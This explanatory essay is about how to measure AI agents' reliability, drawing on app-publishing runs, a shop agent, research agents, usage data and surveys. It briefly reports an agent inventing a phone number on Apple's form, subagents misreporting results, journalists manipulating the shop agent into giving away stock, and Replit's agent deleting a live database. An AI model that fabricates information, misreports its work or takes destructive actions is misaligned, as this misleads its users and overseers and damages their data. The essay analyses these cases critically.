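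This way of counting is suitable for measuring whether an agent has the skills to publish an app. A company that wants the job done unattended should count all five, because a crash stops the work whether or not the agent caused it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgment call.

In one case, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, and nobody intervened because nobody noticed until the researchers read the transcript. They had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent an answer. An agent that hides a problem can therefore do better on an intervention count than one that asks about it.

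### What one run can show

A single success is weak evidence of reliability. The method used earlier for The Last Ones shows that one success in one run is compatible with any success rate from 2.5% to 100%.

Selective publication can make such results look even better. If 20 teams each try a task once, and agents succeed at it 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one team succeeds, and that team is the most likely to write about it. Readers need to know how many other attempts were made.

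Kapoor and colleagues recommend these tests mainly as an early warning, and one success may be enough to provide it. They told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon submit apps in bulk. Setting up the environment took about eight hours of work and $50, but a spammer would only have to do it once and could tolerate many rejections.

The run also did not include the part of the task that would have depended most on feedback. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to work out what they wanted and revise the app.

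### A shop with real customers

In June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put an agent in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's office. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed stock, prices and customers for several weeks. Kapoor and colleagues report that it lost a substantial amount of money through poor planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and more locations, the business made a weekly profit. Several things had changed between the phases, so the newer models may not fully explain the improvement.

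During the second phase, journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the agent into giving away stock. An agent can make money from ordinary customers and still lose money to a determined one, so an owner can't tell from a profitable week how the shop would do once people learn to exploit it. Andon Labs has since given another agent, Luna, a three-year lease on a shop, where its job includes hiring staff.

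### Research questions without a known answer

Research seldom has an endpoint as clear as Apple's approval of the app. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus credits for computing. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

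The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and finished two papers. The researchers fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had plenty of feedback but made poor use of it. A subagent reviewed their drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the authors later criticised, such as hand-picked test cases. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches to building a detector, dropped them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both finished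 with more than half their model budget unspent.

The agents caught and corrected factual errors, but they didn't correct a wrong choice of direction even after repeated warnings. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

Kirgis and colleagues reran the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a better dataset, but its experiments were again too small to settle the question, and it made no original contribution. It had the opposite problem with its budget, using up the $3,000 in just over two days.

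The grading has weaknesses. The researchers who graded the papers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed instead. Some of the researchers are also publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias.

There was also no human comparison, so the rejections don't establish that the agents were worse than a person with the same time. The authors had spent months on their own papers, and a researcher with six days might have failed too. But more time alone seems unlikely to have made the agents' papers acceptable, since the authors objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the reasoning, and the agents left much of their budget unused.

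### How often people step in

Developers can see how people use agents on far more tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The main measure is turn length, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat.

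Longer turns don't necessarily mean a better agent, because turn length also depends on how fast the model works and how big the user's project is. Turn length grew smoothly even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits also played a part.

The number of interruptions is just as hard to interpret. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, but Claude probably didn't work worse for experienced users. They were about twice as likely to let it act without approving each step, so they had more reason to interrupt when something went wrong.

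Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude | To collect test results or other diagnostic information | 21% |
| Claude | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| Claude | To ask for missing login details or access | 12% |
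| Claude | To get approval before acting | 11% |
| User | To add technical context or correct something | 32% |
| User | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| User | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| User | The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
| User | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the users' first two reasons suggest a problem with the agent's work, and some of the missing context was probably information the user had forgotten to give. Counting every interruption as a failure would therefore exaggerate the failure rate, but leaving interruptions out would hide the cases in which the agent needed the user to step in.

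Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these figures are better evidence of improvement than either alone, because less careful supervision could explain the drop in interventions but not the higher success rate. Some of the change may still come from staff getting better at choosing tasks and writing instructions.

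OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful research tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. The agents' success rate on tasks of this length is therefore more than twice their success rate without help. Some of the tasks in which people intervened might have succeeded anyway, because people may intervene just to save time.

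OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Such exclusions can make the overall success rate hard to determine. For example, if a classifier can't judge 30% of tasks and finds that agents succeeded at 40% of the rest, the rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 28% to 58%.

### Teams that run agents in production

A developer's usage data covers only its own products. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents on many different models. They received 306 responses between July and October 2025 and based their main results on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with pilots.

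In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks, and it makes its own choices only within each stage.

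Frequent checks by people can make an unreliable agent useful. In the simple model from earlier, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If a person reviews its work after every ten steps and fixes nine out of ten faulty stretches, the success rate rises to about 91%. The agent itself is no better, so the company's success rate doesn't show how well the agent would do alone.

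Teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. One agent that investigates faults in computer systems can only write reports for engineers, and several others work in a sandbox, where software checks their changes before they go live.

Deployed agents often received feedback late or not at all. A coding agent can run tests, but an insurance team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval takes too long or the company loses money. This partly explains why 74% of the systems relied on people to check the agent's work. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers. They used user feedback, monitoring and trials comparing versions instead.

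The percentages are imprecise because every question was optional and few people answered. The figure of 68% comes from 60 answers and the figure of 74% from 31. Even with a random sample, the 95% intervals would be about 56–80% and 59–90%. Pan and colleagues instead recruited respondents at agent conferences, through an online course and on social media, and acknowledge that many probably came from their own professional networks. The study also concentrated on systems that had reached users, so teams that gave up because their agents were unreliable would be missing, though their experience is just as relevant.

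### How people's choices change the success rate

People choose which tasks to give agents, so an agent's success rate on those tasks can differ from its success rate on all the work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and a company has equal numbers of each. If staff give it 80% of the easy tasks but only 20% of the hard ones, it succeeds at 76% of the tasks it receives, but it would succeed at only 55% of all the work.

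The same effect can hide progress. Suppose a new model succeeds at 50% of the hard tasks, and staff now trust it with everything. The measured success rate falls to 70%, even though the new model is better than the old one. OpenAI reduces this problem by grouping tasks according to how long they would take a person, but people can still pick the more suitable tasks within each group. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up very little of what its researchers' agents wrote, so these success rates are weak evidence of how agents would do at that work.

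Human repairs can also make an agent look better than it is. If a programmer fixes a line of the agent's code before using it and doesn't mention the fix, the session is still recorded as a success. Anthropic notes that it can't see any human review that happens after an agent's output leaves its system. To measure these repairs, a company could keep a copy of the agent's original work and compare it with what people eventually used.

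Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents they report on and choose which figures to publish. Outsiders can't check most of the data, partly because it comes from private conversations. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Trends in each company's figures are somewhat more informative than the levels, as long as its users, tasks and definitions stayed the same. Anthropic's users did change, since the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

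### Real use compared with benchmark scores

Anthropic compares the length of Claude Code turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. Even the longest 0.1% of turns lasted only about 42 minutes, and Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because METR's figure measures how long tasks take people. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of its work would take a person three and a half hours. People may also have good reason to keep turns short, since the same model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Short turns therefore don't prove that users are too cautious.

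The two kinds of evidence agree on other points. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also did much better at engineering than at open-ended design. Damage to existing code, which SlopCodeBench measures, appeared in a real project too. Kapoor and colleagues describe a $20,000 experiment in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, but once it reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else.

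The app run suggests that benchmarks can also score agents too low. A test that allowed no human help would have failed the agent at Apple's security dialog, although the agent could do nearly everything else. Getting work accepted in practice also isn't always harder than passing an automated grader. Software maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, but Apple accepted an app with a switch that didn't work.

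### Incidents without a count of uneventful runs

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The incident shows that an agent with access to live data can do such damage, but not how often this happens, because nobody outside the company knows how many runs with the same access ended without trouble. One deletion in a thousand such runs would be alarming, while one in ten million might compare well with the rate for human staff.

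Ranking products by their number of incidents can put them in the wrong order. If one agent causes ten reported incidents in 10 million sessions and another causes two in 100,000, the second agent's rate is 20 times as high. The number of incidents is also uncertain, because companies may not disclose some and may never notice others.

Anthropic's data gives a rough idea of how often agents could do lasting damage. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 calls would take 0.8 irreversible actions on average, though some agents take many and others none. This isn't a failure rate, since most of these actions are presumably correct. Claude classified the calls, and some of them may have come from tests with no real effects.

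A company can act on an incident without knowing how often such incidents happen. If an agent doesn't need to delete live data, removing its permission to do so has little downside and prevents the worst outcome. If the agent does need that permission, the company has to weigh the risk against the benefit. Estimating the risk requires someone to log the uneventful runs as well as the failures.
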